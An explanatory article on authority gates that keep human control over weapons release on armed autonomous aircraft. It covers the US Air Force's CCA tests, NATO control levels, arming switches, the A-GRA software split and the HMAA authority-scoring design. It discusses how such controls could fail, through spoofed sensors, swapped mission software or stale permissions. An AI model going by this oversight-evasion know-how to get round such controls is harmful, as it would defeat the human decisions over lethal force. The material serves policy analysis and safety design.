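# Authority gating on armed autonomous aircraft: human control over flight commands and weapons access

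## Armed uncrewed aircraft and the idea of an authority gate

An authority gate is a mechanism that blocks a command on an autonomous aircraft unless the current permission covers it. On an armed aircraft, a gate can let the onboard software keep flying the aircraft while the weapons stay locked. The idea has become practical because air forces are buying uncrewed jets that carry missiles and do much of their own flying, and the US Air Force has said that only a person will decide to fire from one.

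Uncrewed aircraft carried weapons long before they could do much by themselves. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert et al., 2021) dates the first US experiments to the early 1970s, with a family of "remotely piloted vehicles" called the BGM-34. Technical problems hampered the last version, as did the 1979 SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union, which treated it as a cruise missile. A Predator drone first fired a Hellfire missile on 16 February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by the end of that year. By 2021, at least 20 countries had armed drones.

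The newest armed aircraft are closer to fighters. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying jets to fly alongside crewed ones such as the F-35. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026) describes them as semi-autonomous. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the two CCA types, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target. The other, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has since fired one too. The Air Force has ordered both into production and wants at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Turkey and Australia have fired missiles from similar jets.

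### Drones, loitering munitions and autonomous jets

A crew on the ground uses a data link to fly a remotely piloted drone such as the Predator. The drone may navigate between points on autopilot, but people choose the targets and fire the weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses that division of labour to distinguish drones from autonomous weapons in its *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A*.

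A weapons-capable autonomous aircraft relies more on software. Flight autonomy software keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy software decides tactics and tasks, such as where to patrol or what to track. A person assigns the aircraft a task and leaves most of the flying to it, so that person can do something else, including flying another jet. In *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, Trevithick (2026) reported in October on a test in which an F-22 pilot controlled one of Anduril's aircraft from the cockpit for the first time.

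A loitering munition waits over an area and attacks by flying into its target. Barrie and colleagues distinguish armed drones, which normally return, from munitions that attack directly, which do not. Azerbaijan used both types against Armenia in 2020. Its Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones carried small guided munitions and could stay airborne for 27 hours, while its Israeli Harops had built-in warheads and could fly for about nine hours.

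An authority gate can lock the weapons on a TB2 or a CCA without restricting flight, because flying and firing are separate acts. A Harop's attack is itself a manoeuvre, so a gate can lock the weapon only by forbidding some of the flying.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate the use of armed uncrewed aircraft classify them by the human's role in decisions to use force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human approval or supervision.

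The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This class includes some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch, so a person in the loop chooses what to attack but may not control the last seconds of the missile's flight.

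The primer's terms only loosely match Pentagon policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in that policy. The primer also contrasts fully autonomous weapons with supervised ones, whereas the directive's definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts weapons as autonomous even when an operator supervises them and can shut them off.

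Definitions of an autonomous weapon also vary outside the US. The ICRC defines one as a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, so its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes mines and certain loitering munitions. Barrie and colleagues' much narrower definition of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes mines, because the weapon must find and categorise legitimate targets in a complex environment and be able to abort if the harm to civilians would be disproportionate.

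These definitions share a focus on selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC paper explicitly says that autonomy in navigation alone does not make a system an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) makes the general point that autonomy in particular functions does not make a whole system autonomous. The question of whether an aircraft is autonomous therefore needs to specify a function. If we extend the loop terms to cover flying as well as firing, one jet can be in all three modes at the same time: nobody supervises the small corrections that keep it level, a pilot watches its route and can change it, and the missile does not launch until the pilot approves the shot.

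US policy leaves room for this. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while its critics often call for meaningful human control. According to a 2018 government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system."

### Capability, permission and legal authority

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which announced the July test, states that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. A few lines later, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapon systems, seems to contradict this by saying the tests confirm that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

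Both can be true, because White is describing what the software can do, and the promise is about what it may do. It can carry out the steps of a missile shot but may not begin them until a person says so. Something has to enforce that rule, and the announcement does not describe what. It also leaves open how much one human decision covers. "Pilot-defined parameters" could mean one missile at one aircraft, or any aircraft of a certain kind in a certain area of sky. Wider parameters leave more of the choice to the software.

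Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Oktenli attaches separate conditions to navigating, transmitting, tracking, nominating a target, recommending an engagement and executing one. A weapon can therefore lose permission to engage but keep permission to navigate, sense, hold a track or return to a designated area.

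Legal authority belongs to people and is separate from all of this. According to the Department of War's summary of the 2023 directive, the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion from international law, that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that determination to a machine.

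The software's permission to act can easily differ from the commander's authority. If the aircraft's sensors fail after a commander has lawfully approved an attack, the gate may withdraw the software's permission even though the commander's authority is intact. The reverse case is more worrying. A permission set before take-off can remain in force after the situation on the ground changes, allowing the software to do something that no commander would now approve.

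An authority gate checks only whether a command has permission. It doesn't change what the software behind it can do, and an unlawful order that passes the gate is still unlawful. Arthur Holland Michel's essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* concerns systems that reject an instruction in order to stay aligned with a higher goal. A gate has no such goal and blocks any command that lacks permission, regardless of its merits.

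In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that an authority gate is needed because policy requires human judgment but doesn't supply a mechanism to enforce it. If a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, the commander is responsible for the result without having made the decision. Oktenli proposes enforcing permission outside the AI, at the point of action, so that an adversary can't unlock the weapon just by fooling the AI. Oktenli has a stake in this argument, having designed HMAA, a 2026 research design that calculates authority levels for autonomous systems. The diagnosis doesn't depend on that design, though, and the Air Force's announcement is a fair example of the gap, since it states a firm rule without explaining how the aircraft enforces it.

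### One patrol, command by command

The imagined patrol below illustrates the idea of an authority gate. It follows the outline of the July test, which Mark Shushnar of Anduril described in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). In that test, the jet took off, its software received a target track, an operator tasked it to engage, and it fired. The gate's settings in the example are invented.

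A commander approves a two-hour patrol to look for hostile aircraft in a block of sky. The pilot of a crewed fighter nearby is the operator. Before take-off, the ground crew loads the permissions. The uncrewed aircraft's software may fly, sense and report freely inside the block. It needs the pilot's approval to enter the neighbouring block or access the missile. It may not enter a civilian air corridor to the north, and the pilot cannot override this.

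| What happens | Command from the software | At the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A storm lies across the route | Change course inside the block | Pass |
| Radar picks up an unknown aircraft | Track it | Pass |
| The unknown aircraft leaves the block | Enter the neighbouring area | Hold until the pilot approves |
| It skirts the civilian corridor | Enter the corridor | Refuse |
| It matches the description of a hostile type | Nominate it as a target | Pass |
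| The pilot reads the nomination and wants the option to attack | Arm the missile | Hold until the pilot approves |
| The target comes within range | Release the missile | Hold until the pilot approves this shot at this target |

A hold differs from a refusal in that a person on the other end of the link can supply the missing permission. Nobody on this flight can permit an action that has been refused, so the software has to find something else to do, such as following the unknown aircraft from outside the corridor. Oktenli's June article has four outcomes (act, hand to a human, hold, abort), but on this patrol every hold goes to the pilot, so handing over and holding are the same.

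Nomination passes because it is only a message to the pilot that the software has classified the unknown aircraft as hostile, and it does not by itself lead to the use of force. Weapons access, meaning the onboard software's ability to arm, aim or release a weapon, begins with arming and release. Oktenli argues for the same gradient, in which an autonomous system might reposition or collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike that risks irreversible harm needs a person's affirmative authorisation.

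If the link drops after the pilot has approved arming but before any approval to release, the gate holds the release command for a limited time and refuses it if no approval arrives. The jet keeps its permission to fly and to track, and it returns with the missile on board. This default towards inaction is another of Oktenli's proposals. Without it, the software would decide whether to release the missile when the link was lost. If the link holds and the pilot approves release, the gate passes the command and the missile is launched.

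In Shushnar's account of the real test, a human gives only one command, the tasking, between the track and the shot. In the imagined patrol, the pilot is asked twice. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, but they differ in how late the pilot can change their mind without having to call anything back.

People also made much of the decision before take-off, when they chose the block, the kind of target and the forbidden corridor. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this as the usual pattern. As autonomy rises through their five levels, from software that only offers recommendations to systems that direct themselves, people exercise less judgment at the moment of action and more during design and prior authorisation. They want mandatory human checkpoints at set points of escalation, and the patrol's arming and release holds are checkpoints of this kind.

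Gating is meant to let an aircraft keep flying, observing and returning to base after it loses permission to use force. The aircraft does not release a weapon until a person has approved that use.

The patrol also gives a reason to doubt that locking the weapons keeps a person in the decision to use them. By the time the arming request reaches the pilot, the software has picked out the unknown aircraft, followed it and labelled it a target, and the gate has passed each of those commands without human approval. *Losing the Loop*, the first part of the same essay, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns that people in this position keep the authority to decide, but the machine's ranking and framing of the information partly settles the decision, and they have less and less time to think it over. A pilot with ten seconds and one label on a screen can withhold approval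 but may have little to base that choice on.

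## Separating control of the aircraft from control of its weapons

A gate can lock an aircraft's weapons in flight only if flying and firing have separate controls. Military aviation had such controls long before anyone proposed gating AI. NATO's standard for drone control stations separates them, and fighter cockpits have an arming switch that doesn't affect flight. The US Air Force's newest software standard also divides an aircraft's functions in two, but it separates flying from tactics rather than flying from firing.

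### NATO's five levels of interoperability

NATO countries bought their drones separately, and most types came with their own control station, data link and message formats. STANAG 4586, a NATO standardisation agreement, sets common interfaces so that one country's station can operate another country's drone. A country can share access to only part of a drone, so the draft text of Edition 3 defines five levels of interoperability.

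| Level | What the control station can do | Example on an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive or pass on sensor data indirectly | View footage that another station has forwarded |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | Watch the live picture |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | Point the camera, operate the weapons |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | Change the route or altitude |
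| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | Take off and land |

Level 3 covers control of the payload, and Level 4 covers control of the air vehicle. NATO defines the air vehicle as the platform with all its flight systems but without its payload or data link. The payload is whatever the drone carries to do its job, including weapons, sensors, chaff and pamphlets. A station with Level 4 but not Level 3 can therefore fly an armed drone without being able to fire from it, while a station with Level 3 but not Level 4 operates the weapons.

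This works only because Edition 3 makes the levels independent of one another. An earlier scheme, shown in *Interoperability Levels*, a slide on the Federation of American Scientists' website, was cumulative. Its Level 4 meant Level 3 plus control of the aircraft, so any station that could fly the drone could also operate its payload, and nobody could hand over the flying while keeping control of the weapons. NATO changed the definitions to allow more flexible operations, and its example of the new independence is a sensor, so weapons safety may not have been the motive.

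Edition 3 also lets a station hold Levels 3, 4 or 5 for control only or for monitoring only. A crew with full Level 4 and monitor-only Level 3 could fly the drone and see the state of its missiles but not command them. NATO also defines handover as passing control of the drone, the payload or both, which would let one unit give another control of the flying while keeping control of the weapons. Commands for the drone and the payload can travel over separate data links.

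The levels are still a coarse way to control weapons. Level 3 covers everything on board without distinguishing a camera from a missile, so a commander who wants another unit to steer the camera but never to fire needs a more specific rule. Planners can also tie payload actions to waypoints, and NATO's definition of waypoint control includes weapons among the things that waypoints can direct. In such a plan, changing the route may change what the payload does, even though different levels cover the route and the payload.

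A NATO level describes which controls a station has, not how autonomous the drone is. On a scale of authority levels, a higher step lets the machine do more without a person, but a station at NATO Level 4 might steer the drone turn by turn or send it a route and not intervene. Edition 3 of the standard also doesn't cover operators' proficiency or each country's way of operating, so a station may be technically able to fire when its crew has no authority to. The current edition is NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017).

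### Arming switches and release consent

The pilot of a crewed fighter flies with a stick and throttle, which work the same way whether or not the weapons are live. Firing takes separate, deliberate actions. The pilot first turns on a master arming switch. While that switch is off, pressing the release button should release nothing. The pilot then gives a second permission, called release consent, by pressing the button or trigger for a particular shot. Ground crews add another barrier with safety pins, which they remove shortly before take-off.

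A pilot can consent to a weapon's release without choosing the exact moment it happens. In automatic bombing modes, which are decades old, the pilot designates a target and holds down the button, and a computer drops the bomb when it calculates that the bomb will hit. If the pilot lets go before that moment, the bomb stays on the aircraft. General White said that a CCA can run the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters, which is therefore less new than it sounds. The important questions are how much the software can decide between consent and release, and whether the pilot can still withdraw consent.

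Safety engineers want arming and consent to be independent of the mission software, for reasons that predate AI. Complicated programs contain faults that testing has missed. If one program both selects the target and controls whether the weapon is armed, a single fault could select the wrong target and permit firing at it. If a separate system controls arming, an accidental release requires two failures, and engineers try to ensure that no common cause can produce both.

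An independent lock is also easier to check. A device that only blocks or allows a release has few possible states, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than software that interprets radar data and picks tactics. Mission software also changes often, and if the lock is part of it, every update could change the lock.

An uncrewed jet complicates this because there is no pilot on board to move a switch, so consent arrives as a message. Something on the aircraft has to establish that the message is genuine and apply it to the right weapon and target. If the mission software does that job, weapons consent is no longer independent of that software, even though a person in another cockpit still presses a button. Burak Oktenli's proposal to enforce permission outside the AI, at the point of action, would restore that independence. It adapts the idea of the arming switch to an aircraft whose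 software does much of the pilot's work.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy in A-GRA

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the Air Force's interface standard between an aircraft and its mission autonomy software, divides the work between companies as well as between programs. According to the U.S. Air Force's slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, which performs "primary flight functions". A mission autonomy provider, which can be a different company, writes the software for "tactical and mission level functions".

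Those phrases leave some borderline cases unclear, but the basic division is clear enough. If a CCA turns to follow an unknown aircraft, mission autonomy has decided to follow it, and flight autonomy keeps the jet under control during the turn. The two communicate through A-GRA, which the Air Force's Colonel David Liu and Benjamin Noble call a "platform agnostic messaging standard" in their June slides, *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (2026).

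A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The consortium also produced a development kit for companies that write mission autonomy software. The aircraft manufacturers (Anduril and General Atomics for CCA) must make the mission and flight software work together.

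The Air Force has a commercial reason for the split. It wants to buy the best tactical software from any company without buying that company's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page calls this strategy "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately". According to the page, five companies were competing to supply CCA's autonomy software, which the Air Force planned to choose separately from the airframe.

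Safety certification is another reason to separate flight software from tactical software. The Air Force must certify an aircraft as airworthy, meaning safe to fly, before it flies. If the two kinds of software are isolated, a change in tactics needn't reopen that certification. According to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*, A-GRA lets the Air Force specify which parts of the software are flight-certified and stay largely unchanged. A companion standard for onboard mission systems, the Agile Mission Suite, will provide "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components, according to the 2025 slides.

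A-GRA separates the functions that keep the aircraft flying, which must not fail, from mission autonomy, which changes every few weeks. The arming switch follows the same reasoning. This separation protects the flying but doesn't obviously make the weapons safer, since an airworthy jet can still fire at the wrong aircraft. Choosing a target and manoeuvring for a shot are tactical functions, so by the published definitions they belong to mission autonomy. NATO's levels separate flying from weapons, whereas A-GRA separates flying from tactics, which leaves open whether anything separates the tactics from the release of a missile.

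### Swapping the software, on the ground and in flight

On 12 February 2026, the U.S. Air Force announced that A-GRA was working on both CCA types. Its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* said that RTX Collins had started semi-autonomous flight tests with General Atomics on the YFQ-42, and that Shield AI had done the same with Anduril on the YFQ-44. The claim about Shield AI and Anduril seems to have been premature. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported that the two companies had not yet flown a CCA together, though Anduril's Jason Levin expected them to do so "very soon".

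During the YFQ-42A flight, Collins's mission software, Sidekick, carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an analysis of how such software bears on legal reviews of weapons, calls this a human-on-the-loop arrangement. The flight provides evidence only about flying and tasking the aircraft. As of July, no YFQ-42A had been seen in public carrying even an inert munition, according to The War Zone's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

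By mid-June, the YFQ-44A had switched in flight from Shield AI's software, Hivemind, to Anduril's own, Lattice. Liu and Noble's slides list the switch among A-GRA's accomplishments. Hivemind and Sidekick have also each flown on both companies' prototypes. According to the Air Force's A-GRA page, moving mission software from one type of aircraft to another now takes hours instead of months.

Northrop Grumman has done similar work with Talon IQ, a test aircraft. According to the Lieber Institute, the aircraft flew for three hours in April while control passed between software from Applied Intuition, Accelint and Northrop. On another flight, Hivemind flew it through a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres before Northrop's Prism software took over again. The aircraft kept flying through the changes, as the split is meant to allow.

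On 28 July the Air Force published A-GRA and the Agile Mission Suite standard on a public website, so any company can now read them and try to write software for them. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the Air Force hopes to attract firms from outside the traditional defence industry. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says the benefit is faster updates "without impacting airworthiness".

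Swapping mission software makes the location of a weapons lock much more important. If the rule "do not release without the pilot's approval" existed only inside Hivemind, then after Lattice took over in mid-flight, the aircraft would follow whatever rule Lattice's programmers had written. The Air Force would have to test the lock in every company's software and after every update, and the fast software changes that make A-GRA attractive would make that testing harder. A lock outside the mission software would not change when the software was swapped.

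Approvals that the pilot has already given are a harder case, because it isn't obvious that they should carry over when one program replaces another. A pilot might approve arming because one program labelled a track hostile, and the next program might label the same track differently or with less confidence. The published accounts of the swaps cover manoeuvres and tasks but not this question.

### Weapons permission in the public A-GRA documents

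The Air Force's public descriptions of A-GRA contain no rule about who may permit a weapon to fire. The overview page, the 2025 and 2026 slides and the two press releases cover interfaces, competition, software updates and airworthiness. But these are summaries, and any weapons rule would more likely be in the detailed interface documents.

Two items in Liu and Noble's slides are loosely related to this subject. The flight-test objectives include "geozone management", which presumably means managing areas that an aircraft must stay inside or avoid, like the civilian corridor in the imagined patrol. Another item is a proposal to streamline the messages sent over the air between aircraft and those who command them, with "acks, auths" among the examples. "Acks" are acknowledgements, but "auths" could equally mean authorisations or authentication, and nothing in the line connects it to weapons.

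The same slides list weapons standards under a separate heading. The Weapon Open System Architecture covers how the parts of a munition, such as its seeker, guidance and fuze, work together. The Universal Armament Interface makes it easier to fit a munition to an aircraft, and according to the slides it cut the time this takes from seven and a half years to one and a half. As the slides describe them, both standards are meant to reduce the work of getting a munition to function, and neither covers who may decide to fire it.

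Messages between these systems can use another standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI). The U.S. Air Force released version 2.5 in January 2026 in its *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026). According to the Air Force's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* overview, architectures for aircraft, autonomy, weapons and ground systems all draw on the standard. A UCI message could therefore presumably carry a weapon command or an approval, but the overview does not cover who is entitled to send one.

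CCA may still have a weapons lock. The lock could be in the aircraft's weapons system, outside A-GRA, or specified in documents that the Air Force keeps secret. CCA's requirements were already classified in 2022. When the Air Force announces that a jet complies with A-GRA, the public learns that its mission software is replaceable, but not whether that software can access the missiles.

### Who approves a shot from a CCA

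The Air Force promised human approval of weapons release before it had chosen any company to build a CCA. At a Pentagon roundtable in November 2022, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel told reporters, "There will be a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane." DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'* takes its title from Kunkel's description of how this might work, in which an airman would go through the potential targets and tell the drone which to spare and which to destroy.

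Major General Scott Jobe, who was in charge of requirements at Air Combat Command, used the terms more loosely. He first predicted "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future" and then a human "in or on the loop". The difference is large because a system with a human on the loop can fire unless somebody stops it. But the procedure Jobe described was closer to having a human in the loop. The pilot would select a particular track and tell the CCA to engage it, as if the drone were an extension of the pilot's own weapons bay.

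Jobe expected the pilot to give approval by designating something on a screen or pressing a button. Jobe thought some non-kinetic attacks, such as jamming or cyberattacks, might also need approval, and that they could be "just as bad if things go wrong". A gate that locks only the missiles would not stop a CCA from doing harm with a jammer, which is also payload under NATO's definition.

The generals were willing to let software fly the aircraft. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say (Updated)*, on the same roundtable, reports that Jobe considered automatic take-off, landing, routing and fuel planning already in good shape, along with some ability to hold formation. So from the start, the plan was to automate flight but keep weapons under human control. The promise on weapons was qualified, though. It was for "the foreseeable future", and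 Jobe saw no path "right now" to a fully autonomous drone that would be effective and also respect American values and the law of armed conflict.

In February 2026 an Air Force YFQ-44A began carrying an inert AIM-120 missile, which can't be fired, so that engineers could check its effect on the aircraft's structure and handling. Officials emphasised that a human kept authority over all weapons-release decisions throughout testing, according to SOFX's *U.S. Air Force Releases First Image of YFQ-44A Fury Armed with AIM-120*. As SOFX reports it, that assurance covered the tests but did not address later operations.

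In its July announcement of the first live shot, the U.S. Air Force said that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and it dropped earlier qualifications such as "foreseeable future". It called human oversight a "foundational principle" of the programme and added that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This is the firmest wording of the promise, but the claim about command is hard to take literally, because a jet that loses its data link is temporarily under nobody's command. The Air Force can still keep the narrower promise, that no weapon is released without a person's decision, if the aircraft does not fire while the link is down.

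Two more tests followed in the autumn. In October, a pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone from the cockpit of a nearby F-22, an arrangement Jobe had imagined four years earlier. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) describes this as "tactical control" of the drone. In November, the YFQ-42A fired a missile over the Navy's China Lake range in California, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the target was digital, as in July.

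Both types of aircraft went through similar steps before firing. Crews first flew them with inert missiles to study their handling. They then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon and confirmed that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. For the YFQ-44A, they confirmed this in simulation. The Air Force's release on the YFQ-42A, which Rogoway quotes, describes these steps in almost the same words as the July release.

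The sequence is good evidence that a CCA fires when its operator tells it to. A gate must also prevent the missile from launching when the software is ready to fire but nobody has approved the shot. The Air Force may well have tested this, since crewed aircraft go through comparable checks of their arming systems. Its July account of the test programme states the promise explicitly but doesn't mention such a test.

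## How authority levels are calculated and what each level permits

The Air Force has not published the rules by which a CCA's software gains or loses permission to act. The most explicit public rules of this kind are in HMAA, a research design by Burak Oktenli. HMAA reduces the condition of the sensors, the operator and the surroundings to a single number, which sets how much the machine may do by itself. Oktenli has published only simulated results for HMAA and has filed a provisional patent application on it.

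Oktenli's two main expansions of the acronym HMAA are Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture, used in the first report, and Human-Machine Authority Architecture, used in the version for uncrewed aircraft. Two more appear in Oktenli's other records. The basic calculation stays the same across versions, but the number of levels varies, so a level in one document may have no exact counterpart in another.

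### Four inputs and one number

Oktenli's *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture*, a technical report from March 2026, describes an engine that calculates an authority value, A, between 0 and 1 from four inputs: operator quality, context confidence, environmental threat and sensor trust (τ). The value of A determines which of five tiers, T0 to T4, the system is in.

The calculation is deterministic, so the same inputs and recent history always produce the same tier. An accident investigator could therefore rerun it to see why the machine had a permission at a given moment, which is much harder with a neural network. Recent history matters because the engine has a warning state for bad environments, during which it weights its inputs differently. Separate rules for entering and leaving the warning state keep it from switching rapidly on and off.

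Operator quality fits less well than the other inputs. It presumably raises the score, so a system with a poor operator would get less authority. That makes sense if A measures how far the machine should act on anyone's orders, including the operator's. It makes less sense if A measures how far people can leave the machine alone, because reducing the machine's independence would make it rely more on a poor operator.

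### Why the formula multiplies

Oktenli gives the formula in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an undated research abstract addressed to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency:

A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

- A_base is the base authority, before any deduction for the state of the sensors. Operator quality, context confidence and environmental threat presumably feed into it.
- G(τ) is the gate, a factor that depends on how high sensor trust is now.
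- D(Δτ) is the damping, a factor that depends on how sensor trust is changing.
- τ is sensor trust itself, from 0 to 1.

The March report specifies these functions piece by piece. The score is the product of its factors, so if no factor can exceed 1, the score can't exceed the smallest one. One low factor therefore keeps the score low, however high the others are, and a zero makes it zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the base and sensor trust are both 0.9, and the gate and damping are both 1. Authority is then 0.81. If only sensor trust changes, dropping to 0.3, authority drops to 0.27. In practice, the gate and damping would probably fall too, lowering authority further, because sensor trust enters the formula three times.

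A plain average of the same four numbers after the drop would be 0.8, which barely reflects the sensor failure because good values make up for bad ones. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a comparable policy for software agents. That policy uses a weighted combination of trust, stability and risk, so it has the same weakness in principle. It compensates with an extra rule that immediately restricts authority when the combined score drops sharply. HMAA's formula itself provides some of this protection.

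Multiplying also has drawbacks. Four factors of 0.8 give a product of about 0.41, so a system with nothing seriously wrong can get a low score. And the score doesn't show which factors lowered it. A weak operator with perfect sensors and an excellent operator with jammed sensors could produce the same value of A, although the first case requires a different person and the second requires a different source of information.

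### Where sensor trust comes from

HMAA depends so heavily on τ that it is only as good as the module that supplies τ. Oktenli calls this module SATA and describes it in two rather different ways.

In the DARPA abstract, SATA compares several sensors using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that allows some of the weight from each source to stay unassigned. For a camera in fog, most of the weight can stay unassigned instead of being split between "something is there" and "nothing is there". Oktenli prefers this to the more common Bayesian approach because it needs no prior estimate of how likely an enemy is to be spoofing the sensors (feeding them false signals).

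The method also measures how much sensors contradict each other. In a textbook case, if one sensor assigns 0.8 of its belief to an object being present and another assigns 0.7 to its being absent, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Oktenli treats high conflict as a possible sign of deception. According to the project page for a small ground robot, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a single sensor that disagrees with all the others lowers trust immediately, however reliable it has been.

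Oktenli's *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)* instead builds τ from a chain of signed sensor records, anchored in a tamper-resistant security chip. This method is meant to detect attackers who have got into the network or the operating system. It assumes that the chip itself is intact, and Oktenli lists physical attacks as an open gap. The signatures can show that a reading is recent, unaltered and from the right sensor, but they can't reveal deception in front of the sensor, such as a decoy filmed by a genuine camera.

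A third module, CARA, takes over after authority has collapsed. According to *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), it uses five kinds of evidence to calculate a recovery score, also from 0 to 1: the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the audit log, confirmation from the operator, whether the anomaly has cleared, and how long the lockout has lasted. The score places the system in one of four phases for gradually restoring authority. Oktenli ran more than 27,000 simulated trials of this module but lists several gaps, including the lack of a formal proof that nothing can bypass it.

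### What each level permits

*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) adapts HMAA to uncrewed aircraft and uses four levels instead of the original five. The summary of that work doesn't list what each level permits, but the DARPA abstract and the rover page list permissions for levels from A3 (highest) to A0 (lowest).

| Level | Limits in the DARPA abstract | Permissions on the rover page |
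|---|---|---|
| A3 | Full autonomy, full speed | Navigates, plans and carries out the mission with no operator input |
| A2 | Restricted, half speed | Keeps to cautious paths and speed limits, and alerts the operator |
| A1 | Minimal, quarter speed, returns home | Loiters or returns to base, and needs operator supervision for anything beyond a safe hold |
| A0 | Authority revoked, motors off | Motors off until an operator sends a recovery command or resets it by hand |

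The two columns are reasonably consistent, although the rover page refers to a "six-tier authority spectrum" in one place and a four-level scale in another. The March report's summary lists labels for the original five tiers but not what each tier permits.

These levels suit a rover, which can stop safely at any time, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a minimum speed to stay in the air. A quarter of its top speed may well be too slow, and switching off its motors at A0 would make it fall. The aircraft version must therefore do something else at the bottom of the scale, and Oktenli reports that it activates a predetermined recovery procedure when its sensors degrade badly.

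Using a single score for all permissions also makes it harder to lock only the weapons, because a lower score restricts flight as well. A designer can avoid this by giving each level its own list of permissions and including basic flight on every list, but then the separation between flight and weapons comes from the lists rather than the formula.

*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes an older design, a prototype control station for several drones with separate levels of autonomy for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. The software on such a station could in principle have full autonomy over the route but none over the weapons. HMAA's single number can't represent that combination without an additional rule.

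### Which levels lock the weapons

Public descriptions of HMAA don't identify any authority level at which a weapon locks. The levels in the DARPA abstract limit speed and motors, and the rover carries no weapon. The summary of the aircraft version covers spoofing, lost links and recovery but doesn't mention weapons.

Oktenli's related designs don't fill the gap. *BLADE-SWARM Governance Node* (2026), for groups of autonomous machines, explicitly claims no weapons-control capability. *BLADE-CUAS Governance Node*, for defence against drones, has four tiers of authority but includes nothing that could stop a drone, by force or otherwise. *BLADE-MARITIME Governance Node* ends its chain of checks in a stage called "effector", which seems to mean whatever carries out the command. In military use the word often means a weapon, but *BLADE-AV Governance Node* (2026), a design for self-driving cars,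 also ends in an "effector". Oktenli has also applied a four-tier HMAA model to banking software, in *BLADE-FINANCE Governance Node* (2026).

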